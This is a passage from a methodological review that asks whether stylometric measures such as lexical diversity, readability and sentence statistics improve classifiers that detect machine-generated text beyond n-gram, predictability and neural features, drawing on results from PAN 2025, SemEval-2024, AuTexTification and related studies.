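This is weak evidence for style. Text length usually depends on the prompt, the output limit and the way researchers collected the human texts. In the essays Kendro and colleagues studied, for example, ChatGPT-4 wrote about twice as much as people did. A rule that labelled everything over 400 words as machine-written would probably have done well on those essays, but it would fail if a user asked for 300 words. The ranking also compares word count, a single number, with individual parts of a much larger representation. Each part can score low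 even if the whole representation matters more than word count.

The study's accuracy figures don't show that style measures add information either. The TF-IDF baseline reached 83.1% on the full, unbalanced collection, and the hybrid reached 81.0% on a balanced one. Always choosing the more common class gives more than 50% on the first collection and exactly 50% on the second, so the two results are not comparable.

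Deleting the word count doesn't remove all information about length from a classifier, because the type-token ratio and entropy also vary with length. When Shan and colleagues deleted the word and sentence counts, accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, but this result alone doesn't rule out that the classifier relied on length. As a better check, they divided the texts into four length ranges and trained a separate classifier for each. Accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 95.3%, which is good evidence that the measures captured more than length.

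A simple precaution is to check how well length alone predicts the class. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, propose tests of this kind for any suspicious feature and treat more than 0.01 bits of usable information as a warning. They found that length differences were a common flaw in collections of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. They also propose a test that calls a feature redundant if it adds less than 0.01 bits of usable information beyond the rest of the text.

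### A sound test

A convincing test trains the same type of classifier on the same texts several times, changing only the inputs.

| Run | Inputs |
|---|---|
| A | Tuned n-grams |
| B | Tuned n-grams and text length |
| C | Tuned n-grams, text length and the style measures |
| D | As C, with the style values shuffled among the texts before training |

The gain from A to B shows how much length adds, and the gain from B to C shows how much the style measures add beyond words and length. Run D has as many features as C but no real style information, so it should score about the same as B. If D also beats B, the apparent gain has some other cause, such as chance or a difference in tuning.

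The n-gram baseline and the combined system should be built and tuned with equal care. For the baseline, this includes keeping punctuation, trying word and character n-grams of different lengths, and using separate validation texts to choose the vocabulary size and regularisation strength (the penalty on large weights). Skurla and colleagues cite a study in which an older type of neural language model, once properly tuned, matched or beat newer designs that had seemed better. A weak n-gram baseline can similarly make style measures look more useful than they are.

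One run of each classifier is not enough to compare them. When Skurla and colleagues trained a replicated detector with three random seeds, its macro F1 on English had a standard deviation of 0.077, far larger than most of the gains researchers hope to find. The limited size of the test set adds uncertainty too, with a standard error of about one percentage point for an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 texts. Comparing the two classifiers' losses text by text is more sensitive than comparing their averages, because both are tested on the same easy and difficult texts.

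Researchers also need to control length in the texts themselves, by cutting every text to about the same number of words, ending at a sentence boundary, before calculating any features. If they only add length as a feature, the classifier may still combine it with the style measures in ways that run B does not capture.

The last requirement is a test on kinds of text absent from training. Skurla and colleagues used a collection with legal documents, tweets and wiki text for training, and news and reviews for testing. One version of their detector had a macro F1 of 0.952 on unseen English texts from the training domains and 0.708 on the new domains. With a gap that large, a gain of one or two points within the training domains is weak evidence of how the measures would do elsewhere.

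## Do style measures improve a classifier that already sees words and n-grams?

Most published comparisons don't include the with-and-without test described above. Some researchers build one detector from word statistics and another from style measures, then report which does better. Others report only a system that combines the two. Style-based detectors have done fairly well in head-to-head comparisons for years. Shan and colleagues cite 2021 work by Fröhling and Zubiaga in which detectors built on lexical diversity, readability and similar features could compete with heavier neural models. That result doesn't show whether adding these features to the neural models would improve them.

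Comparing a style-based detector with a word-based one answers this question only if the style-based detector does better. In that case, the style measures contain information that the word-based classifier was not using, so a good classifier with both should beat the one with words alone. If the style-based detector does worse, its measures could still improve the word-based classifier by correcting some of its errors.

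### The PAN 2025 contest

StylOch, the contest entry by Ochab and colleagues, trained boosted trees on the frequencies of 4,594 features. These were runs of one to three lemmas (dictionary forms of words), runs of one to four parts of speech, pairs of neighbours in a parse tree, and grammatical labels such as tense and number. PAN's strongest baseline was a linear SVM with only 1,000 TF-IDF n-grams.

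PAN ranks systems by the average of five scores. These are AUC; F1; C@1, which is accuracy with partial credit for undecided texts; F0.5u, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision; and one minus the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities). The final test included disguised texts, some written by people trying to hide their style and some by models instructed to write in unusual ways.

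| Test | StylOch | TF-IDF baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released validation texts, mean score | 0.976 | 0.978 | – |
| Hidden validation texts, mean score | 0.933 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| Test texts without disguises, mean score | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.991 |
| Final test, mean score | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.989 |
| Final test, false positive rate | 12.4% | 10.6% | 0.6% |
| Final test, false negative rate | 15.0% | 9.3% | 1.8% |

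StylOch matched the baseline on the released validation texts and did worse everywhere else. The difference between their false positive rates is less reliable than it looks, because PAN averages each rate over subsets of very different sizes. One subset has only 22 human texts, so one error there changes its false positive rate by 4.5 points. The winner's rate is clearly lower than both.

StylOch and the baseline differ in almost everything, not just their features, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the value of the features. Ochab and colleagues trained StylOch on 563,571 texts, of which only 4% came from the contest. More than half came from MAGE, a public collection of reviews, news, stories and other texts, with machine-generated versions from models older than most in the contest. Bevendorff and colleagues describe the baseline as an SVM trained on n-grams from the 3,589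 texts in the validation set. The extra data may have helped StylOch with unfamiliar material, or weakened what its trees learned about the contest's essays, fiction and news. Ochab and colleagues don't report results for a version trained only on the contest's texts.

The classifiers also differ, which has a large effect on the scores. On the undisguised test texts, the smallest version of StylOch scored 0.885. Larger trees, averaged over ten training runs, raised that to 0.921 with the same features. The gain of 0.036 is almost twice the remaining gap to the baseline.

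The contest also doesn't compare style with words, because StylOch contains lemma n-grams, which are word statistics, and has no document-level measures such as mean sentence length or type-token ratio. Ochab and colleagues had tried a feature set that included such measures in earlier work, but left it out of StylOch because it consistently scored lower. A much smaller system by Larson came close to StylOch's score. Bevendorff and colleagues report that it used 40 frequent words and word pairs and 15 punctuation features, and reached a mean score of 0.885, though with a false positive rate of 23.4%.

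Ochab and colleagues suggest that adding TF-IDF features or standardising the frequencies could improve their system. Standardising should make almost no difference to a tree classifier, because rescaling a feature leaves the order of the texts unchanged. Adding the baseline's n-grams would be more informative. If the combined system beat a tree classifier that used only the n-grams, this would show that the grammatical frequencies add some value to the n-grams.

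The proceedings version of the paper by Ochab and colleagues gives lower scores for the same contest, with 0.844 for StylOch, 0.856 for the baseline and 0.899 for the winner. Bevendorff and colleagues traced the lower scores to a calculation error on one subset, and the table uses their corrected figures.

### Designed features and frequencies on the same texts

Przystalski and colleagues trained boosted trees to distinguish the openings of Wikipedia articles from descriptions of the same subjects by six language models. They compared two sets of features on the same texts. One was StyloMetrix, a library of 195 features that linguists designed by hand, including verb tenses, types of pronoun, figures of speech and the type-token ratio. The other had about 3,000 frequencies of lemmas, parts of speech, grammatical links and word forms, which software generated from the texts. No subject appeared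 in both the training and test texts, so the trees could not use vocabulary they had learned for a particular subject.

The table shows the accuracy on balanced pairs of classes, where guessing gives 0.50. The Wikipedia texts averaged 243 tokens, including punctuation.

| Wikipedia against | Average tokens in machine texts | StyloMetrix | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 223 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
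| GPT-4 | 218 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 | 152 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 | 249 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Orca | 144 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Falcon | 152 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The frequencies did better in every comparison. For GPT-4, the hardest of the six models to detect, they cut the error rate from 6% to 2%. This may be partly because GPT-4 overused particular words, such as "significant", "notable" and "despite". The frequency set counts these words directly, whereas a set of 195 broad categories counts them only as adjectives or prepositions.

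Length may explain some of the high scores. StyloMetrix did best against the three models whose texts were much shorter than the Wikipedia ones. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, length alone would separate Wikipedia from Llama 2 about nine times in ten. The type-token ratio, one of the most important StyloMetrix features in the trees that identified the model, also partly reflects length. The GPT and Llama 3 rows are therefore more trustworthy.

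When the trees classified texts among all seven sources at once, the gap was much wider, with a Matthews correlation of 0.72 for StyloMetrix and 0.87 for the frequencies. But the frequency set in this test still included stray blank spaces, which the researchers had removed for the two-way tests. Llama 2 tended to produce double spaces or a space at the start of a text. With the spaces included, the frequency-based trees misclassified 1% of Llama 2 texts as Orca's, compared with 19% for the StyloMetrix trees. In the two-way test between Llama 2 and Orca, without the spaces, accuracy was 0.79 for the frequencies and 0.77 for StyloMetrix. Much of the wider gap therefore probably comes from formatting, at least for these two models.

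StyloMetrix did better than the frequency set at telling a few pairs of models apart. For example, it separated Llama 2 from Falcon with an accuracy of 0.90, against 0.84 for the frequencies. By the reasoning above, StyloMetrix must contain useful information that the frequency set lacks. This is most likely punctuation, which Przystalski and colleagues excluded from the frequency set and which ranked among the most important StyloMetrix features. StyloMetrix would then improve on a baseline without punctuation, but an n-gram baseline that counts commas and full stops might already have the same information.

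The study doesn't report a classifier with both sets, so we can't tell whether the 195 features would have corrected any of the remaining errors. In most rows there were hardly any errors to correct. There was more room for improvement on a second collection, where the researchers trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and tested on news and reviews. The macro F1 was 0.48 for StyloMetrix and 0.54 for the frequencies, both close to guessing, while a logistic regression baseline scored 0.66. Neither set is a promising addition to that baseline, although these scores don't rule out an improvement.

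### Where style measures beat a word-based classifier

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a larger study, *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They compared a linear SVM using 284 linguistic measures with FastText, a classifier that represents a text as the average of its words' learned vectors. They trained both on an extended version of MAGE, in which 30 models continued human texts from the first 30 words. They then tested both on familiar kinds of text and on four new kinds, with machine versions by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two models absent from the training data.

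| Test texts | Score | FastText | 284 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Macro F1 | 0.741 | 0.832 |
| Familiar | AUC | 0.776 | 0.969 |
| New kinds and new models | Macro F1 | 0.605 | 0.811 |
| New kinds and new models | AUC | 0.634 | 0.883 |

Because the style measures outperformed FastText, they would very probably improve a classifier that had only FastText's representation, but they may not improve a stronger word-based classifier. FastText's AUC of 0.776 on familiar texts is low for word statistics. PAN's TF-IDF baseline had an AUC of 0.963 on a final test that included disguised texts. The two collections are too different for a direct comparison, but a gap this large suggests that FastText may be a weak baseline. The study did not include a TF-IDF classifier.

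Many of the 284 measures are also close to word statistics. El Attar and colleagues count 36 emotion measures and 77 psycholinguistic ones, which use ratings of individual words, such as how pleasant or concrete people find them. An average rating is a weighted sum of word frequencies, with weights from a published list instead of the training data. This may help explain why the measures held up so well on new kinds of text. FastText learns little about words that are rare in its training texts, but a rating list still covers them. The measures also include raw counts of words and sentences, so text length may account for part of the advantage.

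### Systems that join style measures to TF-IDF

Several recent systems combine style measures and TF-IDF in one classifier, but their papers usually omit the result without the style measures, so readers can't tell whether those measures improve the classifier.

Jimeno-Gonzalez, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Team SINAI-INTA at PAN 2025*, added 19 measures to the TF-IDF weights of single words. The measures were the numbers of words and sentences, the type-token ratio, mean sentence and word length, the average TF-IDF weight, and the shares of 13 grammatical categories such as nouns, pronouns and punctuation. A logistic regression combined the predictions of a random forest, a set of boosted trees and a linear SVM. The researchers described their margin over PAN's baseline on the validation texts as modest. The table also gives the official scores from the final test.

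| Score | Baseline, validation | Combined system, validation | Baseline, final | Combined system, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.941 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.900 | 0.873 |
| C@1 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.849 |
| F1 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.904 | 0.892 |
| F0.5u | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.943 |
| Mean | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.922 | 0.901 |

The whole gain of 0.005 on the validation texts comes from the Brier score, without which the combined system's average would be slightly lower than the baseline's. The Brier score is better when probabilities are well calibrated. The logistic regression at the end of the combined system produces probabilities, but a linear SVM doesn't by itself. So the gain may well come entirely from the logistic regression rather than the 19 measures. The two systems had the same AUC, meaning they ranked the texts equally well.

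The validation scores may also be biased in the other direction, in favor of the baseline. The description by Bevendorff and colleagues suggests that the baseline learned from the validation texts. If so, its scores on those texts are too high, and the combined system's true margin on them was larger than reported. The final test doesn't have this problem, and the baseline was ahead on all five scores there.

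On that test, the combined system wrongly flagged 2.9% of human texts, compared with 10.6% for the baseline. But it also missed more machine texts (16.2%, compared with 9.3%) and had a lower AUC, so its lower rate of false flags looks more like the result of a stricter threshold than of better evidence. Jimeno-Gonzalez and colleagues give no result for the same classifiers without the 19 measures. Their word features also differ from the baseline's, since they used single words with no limit on the vocabulary.

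A second combined system identifies which model produced a conversation. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) combined 29 style measures with TF-IDF weights of words and characters. It trained a ridge classifier, another kind of weighted sum, on conversations about topics such as booking a flight or returning a damaged item. The classifier chose correctly among six models 98% of the time. Even for the most similar pair, a small and a large version of the same model, it assigned only about 5% of the small model's conversations to the large one. White and colleagues don't report the accuracy of TF-IDF alone on this task. If it was already close to 98%, the style measures could have added little.

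*Style-First Authorship Verification for Academic Integrity in the Generative AI Era* (Jang, Le and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for teachers that compares a student's new essay with the same student's earlier work, instead of judging the essay by itself. The published results come from pairs of Reuters news articles, none of them machine-generated, where the classifier had to decide whether the same journalist wrote both.

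| Features | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Designed style measures only | 0.593 | 0.627 |
| Style measures and token-level features | 0.711 | 0.745 |

The token-level features here are TF-IDF weights and some common style measures. Adding them to the designed measures raised AUC by 0.118 with either classifier. Only the token-level features varied in this comparison, so it doesn't measure what the designed measures add to them. Jang and colleagues also report an improvement of more than 25% over "token-only baselines", but that figure compares their boosted trees (mean score 0.707) with another author's logistic regression (0.562). When both systems use logistic regression, the improvement is 23%, and their token-level features still differ. To measure what the designed measures add, Jang and colleagues would have to retrain their own system without them.

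### Two tests with and without style measures

Tisha, Banu and colleagues (2026), in *Binary-Class AI-Generated Content Detection Through Comprehensive Feature Engineering*, tested what style measures add to word and n-gram features in detecting machine-generated text. They trained an SVM on different combinations of 2,537 features: 2,000 TF-IDF weights for runs of one to three words, 500 for runs of two to four characters, 33 handcrafted measures such as readability and lexical diversity, and four labels for the kind of text. Their data consisted of 1,367 academic papers, essays, stories and news articles, about half of them machine-written, with 274 set aside for testing.

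| Word statistics | Accuracy without the 33 measures | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| Character n-grams | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Both | 51.5% | 51.8% |

The last figure also includes the four labels for the kind of text. The largest gain, 3.3 percentage points, amounts to nine of the 274 test texts. With that many texts and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is three points, so none of the six results is distinguishable from guessing. A neural network, DistilBERT, did no better, at 50.7%. When the word statistics contain no usable signal, the test can't show whether style measures would improve a working detector.

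The data may be at fault. The texts averaged 140 words and 25.6 sentences, or about 5.5 words per sentence. That is implausibly short for academic papers, essays, stories and news, and suggests a problem with either the texts or the sentence splitter.

The study's headline accuracy is 74.5%, up from 51.8% before the researchers kept only the 800 features most strongly associated with the labels. Discarding useless features can help an SVM, but such a large jump is also a typical sign of leakage, where information about the test texts influences the training. In describing the selection step, the researchers do not state that they used only the training texts. El Attar and colleagues, by contrast, state that they fitted all their preprocessing on training texts.

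A rough calculation shows how much leakage could inflate accuracy here. Suppose that all 2,537 features were independent random noise. Over 1,367 texts, the correlation between a noise feature and the label has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √1367, or 0.027. The 800 strongest features would have an average correlation of about 0.041 by chance. If the test texts were also used to select the features, they would show this chance correlation too. Adding up the 800 features, each with the sign it had in training, would shift the total towards the correct label by about 800 × 0.041 = 33, against random variation of √800 = 28. Noise alone would then classify well over 80% of the test texts correctly. The effect would be smaller for real n-grams because they overlap, but it could still easily produce an accuracy of 74.5%. Cross-validation, which gave 72.7%, would not remove the effect if the features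 were selected before the data was split into folds.

The other test that compares a classifier with and without style measures concerns human writers. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) examined how well a classifier can identify a writer when the test topics differ from the training topics. One of its methods masks words that reveal the topic, so the classifier has to rely on the rest of the text.

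| Features | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 77.9% | 4.0 |
| Masked words, style measures and parts of speech | 82.8% | 3.3 |
| Style measures and parts of speech | 79.2% | 2.7 |
| Word n-grams, style measures and parts of speech | 83.3% | 2.6 |

Adding style measures and parts of speech to the masked words raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Of all these studies, this one gives the most encouraging evidence that style measures add something, and it comes from the harder case, where the topic changes. However, masking removes information, and the style features may have restored some of it. The gain would probably be smaller over a baseline that kept all its words, since the same study found that n-grams beat style measures by a large margin, even across topics. Parts of speech may also account for much of the gain, because the study added them together with the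 style measures. Finally, the differences in style between people may not be the ones that separate people from a language model.

### How much of the question do these tests answer?

Style measures have added very little to classifiers of machine text that already see words and n-grams. In the only test that compared a classifier with and without them, performance was at the level of guessing. In other studies, whether style-based classifiers beat word-based ones depended heavily on how good the word-based classifier was. As the previous section explained, n-grams can't fully reproduce variation in sentence length or the distance between repeated words. These measures are the most likely to add something, but they have hardly been tested. StylOch includes neither, nor do the 19 measures used by Jimeno-Gonzalez and colleagues, most of which can be derived at least roughly from counts of words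 and punctuation. White's and Jang's systems include variation in sentence length, but neither group tested how much it helped or tried to distinguish human from machine text.

There is little reason to expect a large gain from adding document-level measures to a well-built TF-IDF detector that is used on the kinds of text it was trained on. PAN's baseline already had an AUC of 0.996 on the validation texts, so even a perfect addition could hardly improve how it ranks them.

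Style measures have far more room to improve a classifier where word statistics fail, as they did on PAN's disguised texts and as FastText did on new kinds of writing. El Attar and colleagues' results make a gain there plausible. Testing this would be easy, since PAN has published the data and the code for its baseline. A researcher would only need to add the measures to the same SVM, retrain it on the same texts, and compare the errors.

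## Do style measures help a detector that already uses predictability or a neural network?

Many strong detectors use a language model, either to score how predictable a text is or to turn the text into a learned representation. Both methods use word order and context, so a style measure can add less to them than to word counts. In the most detailed test, style measures gave at most a small gain. Most of the gain came from lexical diversity, and it was larger for identifying which model wrote a text than for telling machine text from human text.

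### Three numbers for each word

Perplexity reduces a whole text to one number. Przybyła, Duran-Silva and Egea-Gómez, in *I've Seen Things You Machines Wouldn't Believe*, kept three numbers for every token instead. A language model goes through the text from left to right and gives every word w in its vocabulary a probability p(w) of coming next. At each position, the detector records:

- the log-probability of the word the writer used;
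- the log-probability of the likeliest word;
- the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p(w) log p(w), which is high when many words are about equally likely.

Suppose a model predicts the word after "Nobody else" and gives "was" a probability of 1/2, "knew" 1/4, and "spoke" and "moved" 1/8 each. The writer used "spoke". The table uses base-2 logarithms to compare this position with one where eight words are equally likely.

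| Number recorded | After "Nobody else" | Eight equally likely words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the word used | −3 | −3 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest word | −1 | −3 |
| Entropy | 1.75 | 3 |

Both positions contribute equally to perplexity, because the word used has a probability of 1/8 in each. The other two numbers show that the writer passed over a much likelier word in the first position and had no likelier word to choose in the second. If a model picks words at random according to its own probabilities, the average surprise of those words (their negative log-probability) equals the average entropy. Chatbots often choose likelier words than this random sampling would, so surprise below the entropy suggests a machine. The surprise of "spoke" is 3 and the entropy at its position is 1.75, which is weak evidence of a human writer.

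A detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, so Przybyła and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, as stand-ins. This gives 12 numbers per token, for up to 128 tokens. A recurrent neural network processes these numbers one token at a time, in both directions, and outputs a probability for each class.

These numbers already reflect part of what style measures capture. Language models usually give a higher probability to a word that has already appeared in the text, so repetitive text also tends to be predictable. But the network receives at most 128 tokens, so a style measure computed on all of a longer text can include evidence that the network doesn't receive.

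### Adding 26 measures to predictability

Skurla and colleagues rebuilt this detector, which had competed in AuTexTification, a 2023 contest with texts in English and Spanish. The contest's two tasks were to tell human from machine text and to identify which of six models wrote a machine text. The test texts were news and reviews, two kinds of writing absent from the training texts.

The first table shows the neural parts' scores from a single run, before the researchers added any document-level measures. The encoder is RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further on the contest's texts. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 on the first task and 0.17 on the second.

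| Inputs | Human or machine, English | Human or machine, Spanish | Which model, English | Which model, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.564 | 0.551 | 0.573 | 0.583 |
| Predictability | 0.887 | 0.764 | 0.478 | 0.421 |
| Both | 0.810 | 0.717 | 0.584 | 0.592 |

Predictability was much better than the encoder, a large neural network, at recognising machine text, but the encoder was better at identifying which model wrote it. Combining the two made detection worse than using predictability alone, probably because the encoder learned cues that worked on the training genres and the combined network relied on them too much.

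Skurla and colleagues tested style measures with a random forest. Its baseline features were grammatical statistics (163 for English), such as the frequencies of parts of speech, dependency links, named entities and rare words. They added 26 style measures in seven groups: lexical diversity (6 measures), sentence structure (4), repetition (2), word-level statistics such as mean word length (3), functional markers such as hedges (5), readability (2) and punctuation (4). They ran the test with and without the class probabilities from the predictability network. The scores are macro F1, averaged over three random seeds.

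| Features in the forest | Human or machine, English | Human or machine, Spanish | Which model, English | Which model, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.409 | 0.502 | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Grammar and style | 0.427 | 0.527 | 0.422 | 0.446 |
| Grammar and predictability | 0.875 | 0.770 | 0.493 | 0.453 |
| Grammar, predictability and style | 0.877 | 0.779 | 0.501 | 0.463 |
| The same, with newer language models for predictability | 0.889 | 0.867 | 0.557 | 0.542 |

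The 26 style measures raised the score by 0.015 to 0.025 when the detector did not use predictability, and by 0.002 to 0.010 when it did. Replacing GPT-2 and its Spanish counterparts with newer multilingual models raised the score by a further 0.012 to 0.088, so a developer would usually gain far more from better predictability scores than from style measures.

All eight gains are positive, which may reflect a small real effect, but the tests reuse the same texts and so aren't independent. The gains are also small compared with the variation between seeds. In the forest without predictability, adding the style measures increased the standard deviation from less than 0.01 to between 0.028 and 0.057. With three runs, the standard error of each average is therefore 0.016 to 0.033, about as large as the gains or larger.

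Differences in implementation matter even more. The English detector that combines predictability with the encoder scored 0.740 in the original paper, 0.603 when Skurla and colleagues ran the published code, and 0.810 in their own reconstruction. They cite differences in how the data were split and when training stopped, among other causes. Given these gaps, an advantage of 0.01 between two separately built systems would be very weak evidence that one design is better.

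### Lexical diversity and everything else

Skurla and colleagues then removed each of the seven groups in turn and retrained the forest each time. They also shuffled each group's values in the final model, the one with newer language models. The table shows how far macro F1 fell, with negative numbers meaning it rose.

| Change | Human or machine, English | Human or machine, Spanish | Which model, English | Which model, Spanish | Average |
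|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove lexical diversity, no predictability | 0.025 | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| Remove lexical diversity, original predictability | −0.007 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| Remove lexical diversity, final model | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Shuffle lexical diversity, final model | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| Shuffle predictability, final model | 0.407 | 0.343 | 0.269 | 0.178 | 0.299 |

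Lexical diversity was the only feature group that clearly contributed to the final model, and it helped mostly with identifying which model wrote a text. For telling machine from human text, it raised the score by 0.001 in English and 0.006 in Spanish. Removing any of the other six groups changed the average score by no more than 0.001.

Removing the six lexical diversity measures also lowered performance more than adding all 26 measures had raised it. Without predictability, the average drop was 0.038 and the average gain was 0.019. With the original predictability scores, the figures were 0.016 and 0.007. This suggests that the other 20 measures made the random forest slightly worse, so the six alone would probably have worked better than all 26. A random forest samples its features at random, so it can pick weak features in place of useful ones.

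Root TTR was among the most influential of the six. High values made the forest more likely to predict "machine" on the first task. On the second, they made it more likely to predict one of the three models from the BLOOM family and less likely to predict one of the three from OpenAI. Root TTR tends to rise with text length, but the forest still used word count, which belongs to a different group, when Skurla and colleagues removed lexical diversity. The loss therefore reflects more than missing information about length.

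Style may help more with identifying which model wrote a text. Predictability is enough to detect machine-generated English with few errors, but it is enough to identify the right model only about half the time. All six models produce fairly predictable text, and they may differ more in how repetitive their text is.

### How far do these results reach?

The English forest without predictability scored 0.409 to 0.427 at telling human from machine text, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. What it learned from legal documents, tweets and encyclopedia articles evidently led to wrong answers on news and reviews. Because this classifier failed, its ablation results are poor evidence about which features help a working one. The Spanish version, at about 0.50 to 0.53, was hardly better. The results for identifying which model wrote a text are more informative, since scores above 0.40 are well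 above the 0.17 expected from guessing.

The baseline also contained grammatical statistics rather than n-grams. The gains came from adding style measures to grammatical statistics, with or without predictability, and a detector that already has good word statistics might gain less. The age of the generators also limits the results. The newest was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022, and the other five were considerably weaker. Such models were known to repeat themselves, so lexical diversity may not be as useful for detecting text from current chatbots.

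The design could have hidden some of the value of style measures, because the forest learned from the predictability network's output probabilities. If the network had trained on the same texts, those probabilities would have been more reliable than they are on new texts, and the forest could have made little use of anything else. The usual precaution is to train the network several times, leaving out different texts each time, and to give the forest only the predictions for the texts left out. Skurla and colleagues don't describe this step.

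Their final model scored higher than mdok, a detector that uses a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters, at telling human from machine text (0.889 to 0.763 in English and 0.867 to 0.679 in Spanish). In both languages, mdok was better at identifying which model wrote a text. The comparison favours the forest, because Skurla and colleagues had tuned their system extensively on this dataset and ran mdok once with standard settings. Style doesn't explain the forest's higher scores either, since predictability alone had already reached 0.887 in English.

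### Combining style with a neural detector

Skurla and colleagues also added a second classifier to their full neural detector, which combines the encoder, predictability, word frequency and a grammar check. The second classifier used the detector's output probabilities and document-level linguistic features. With boosted trees and the original language models, macro F1 for telling human from machine text fell by 0.001 in English and 0.017 in Spanish, while macro F1 for identifying the model that wrote a text rose by 0.015 and 0.023. With the newer models, it rose by 0.012 to 0.040 on all four tests. These results are from single runs, and the gains may have come partly from correcting the detector's badly calibrated probabilities.

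Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025) found a larger benefit in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*. They averaged the scores of three detectors, with weights of about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The first is a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The second makes 20 versions of the text with short stretches altered, and measures how far the original's log-likelihood exceeds their average. Machine text tends to score high because most changes make it less probable. The third is a random forest that uses five style measures. They trained with text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then tested how well the combination could tell scientific papers from text by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and from paraphrased machine text.

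| Detectors in the average | Accuracy | AUC | Human scientific texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 94.2% | 0.978 | 5.8% |
| Without RoBERTa | 89.7% | 0.951 | 7.9% |
| Without the likelihood test | 91.1% | 0.961 | 6.4% |
| Without style | 92.0% | 0.969 | 8.6% |

Accuracy on 10,000 texts is 2.2 points higher with the style branch than without it, far more than sampling error would explain. This suggests that style adds something to a neural network and a predictability score together, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. One of the five style measures is the text's perplexity under a simple n-gram model, so removing the style branch also removes some information about predictability. The researchers also rescaled the remaining two weights instead of searching for the best ones, which may exaggerate the drop in accuracy.

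The style forest may have reduced false positives just by lowering the average score. By itself, it caught only 65% of machine texts, so it seems to give low scores in general. Including low scores in the average moves some human texts below the threshold of 0.5, even if those scores add little information. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, improved by only 0.009.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The style forest's precision and recall imply an F1 of about 0.72, but the reported value is 0.780. The accuracies for the three kinds of machine text in the test set imply that the full ensemble detected 90.6% of the machine texts, but its reported recall is 93.1%. With discrepancies of this size, a gain of about two points needs independent confirmation.

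### Lexical diversity and RoBERTa

The largest reported gain comes from SemEval-2024 Task 8, a contest that covered several kinds of text and several generators. In *PetKaz at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, Petukhova, Kazakov and Kochmar (2024) fed RoBERTa's representation of each text into a small neural network, with or without various style measures. They trained it once on all the contest's training texts and once on a reduced set, which kept every machine text but only the human texts from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The table shows accuracy on the development texts, half of which were human.

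| Added to RoBERTa's representation | All training texts | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Lexical diversity (10 measures) | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Readability and text statistics | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| N-grams with most content words masked | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| All measures except those n-grams | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Lexical diversity removed about 70% of the errors with the reduced training set but none with the full set. Because the gain depends so heavily on the choice of training texts, it can't serve as a general estimate of what lexical diversity adds. Petukhova and colleagues also chose their final system using these development texts, so 0.95 is probably somewhat optimistic.

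That system scored 0.91 on the contest's final test, against 0.88 for the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa, and came 12th of 124. It wrongly flagged 18% of the human texts. There is no final-test score for RoBERTa's representation alone with the reduced training set, so the 0.03 advantage could come from the choice of training texts, the lexical diversity measures or both.

The relative usefulness of the measures does match the replication. Lexical diversity was the only group that helped on its own, and adding other measures to it lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90. El Attar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a detector with no neural or predictability features. In one set of tests on seven families of generators, removing lexical richness lowered the score most for four of them, by up to 0.095, while removing any other group never lowered it by more than 0.022. But for text from the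 GLM family, removing lexical richness raised the score by 0.016. Shan and colleagues' ranking, described earlier, also put lexical diversity and entropy at the top. The studies agree much more on which group matters than on how much it adds.

### Combinations that leave the question open

In the same contest, Alecakir, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Groningen Team A at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, combined style measures, TF-IDF and predictability in one neural network. On the English human-or-machine task, the network labelled every test text as machine-written and scored an accuracy of 0.525, against a baseline of 0.884. On the task of naming the source, it labelled every text "ChatGPT". The researchers conclude that their features contributed almost nothing, but the result is easy to misread because the network gave every text in each task the same label.

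Their own measurements suggest a different explanation, which is that the features contained plenty of information that the network didn't learn to use. Human and machine texts in the English test set differed by 1.62 standard deviations in noun frequency and by 1.59 in pronoun frequency. If noun frequencies follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of text, a single well-placed threshold would classify about 79% of a balanced set correctly. The result therefore reflects the network's training more than the value of style measures.

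*NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a more successful system, which combines style and readability measures with a score from ModernBERT, a newer encoder, and a score computed sentence by sentence. The full system reached an F1 of 0.9685 for the machine class, while style alone, the best of the three parts, reached 0.9174. Labelling every text as machine-written would give 0.7988, because about two-thirds of the test texts are.

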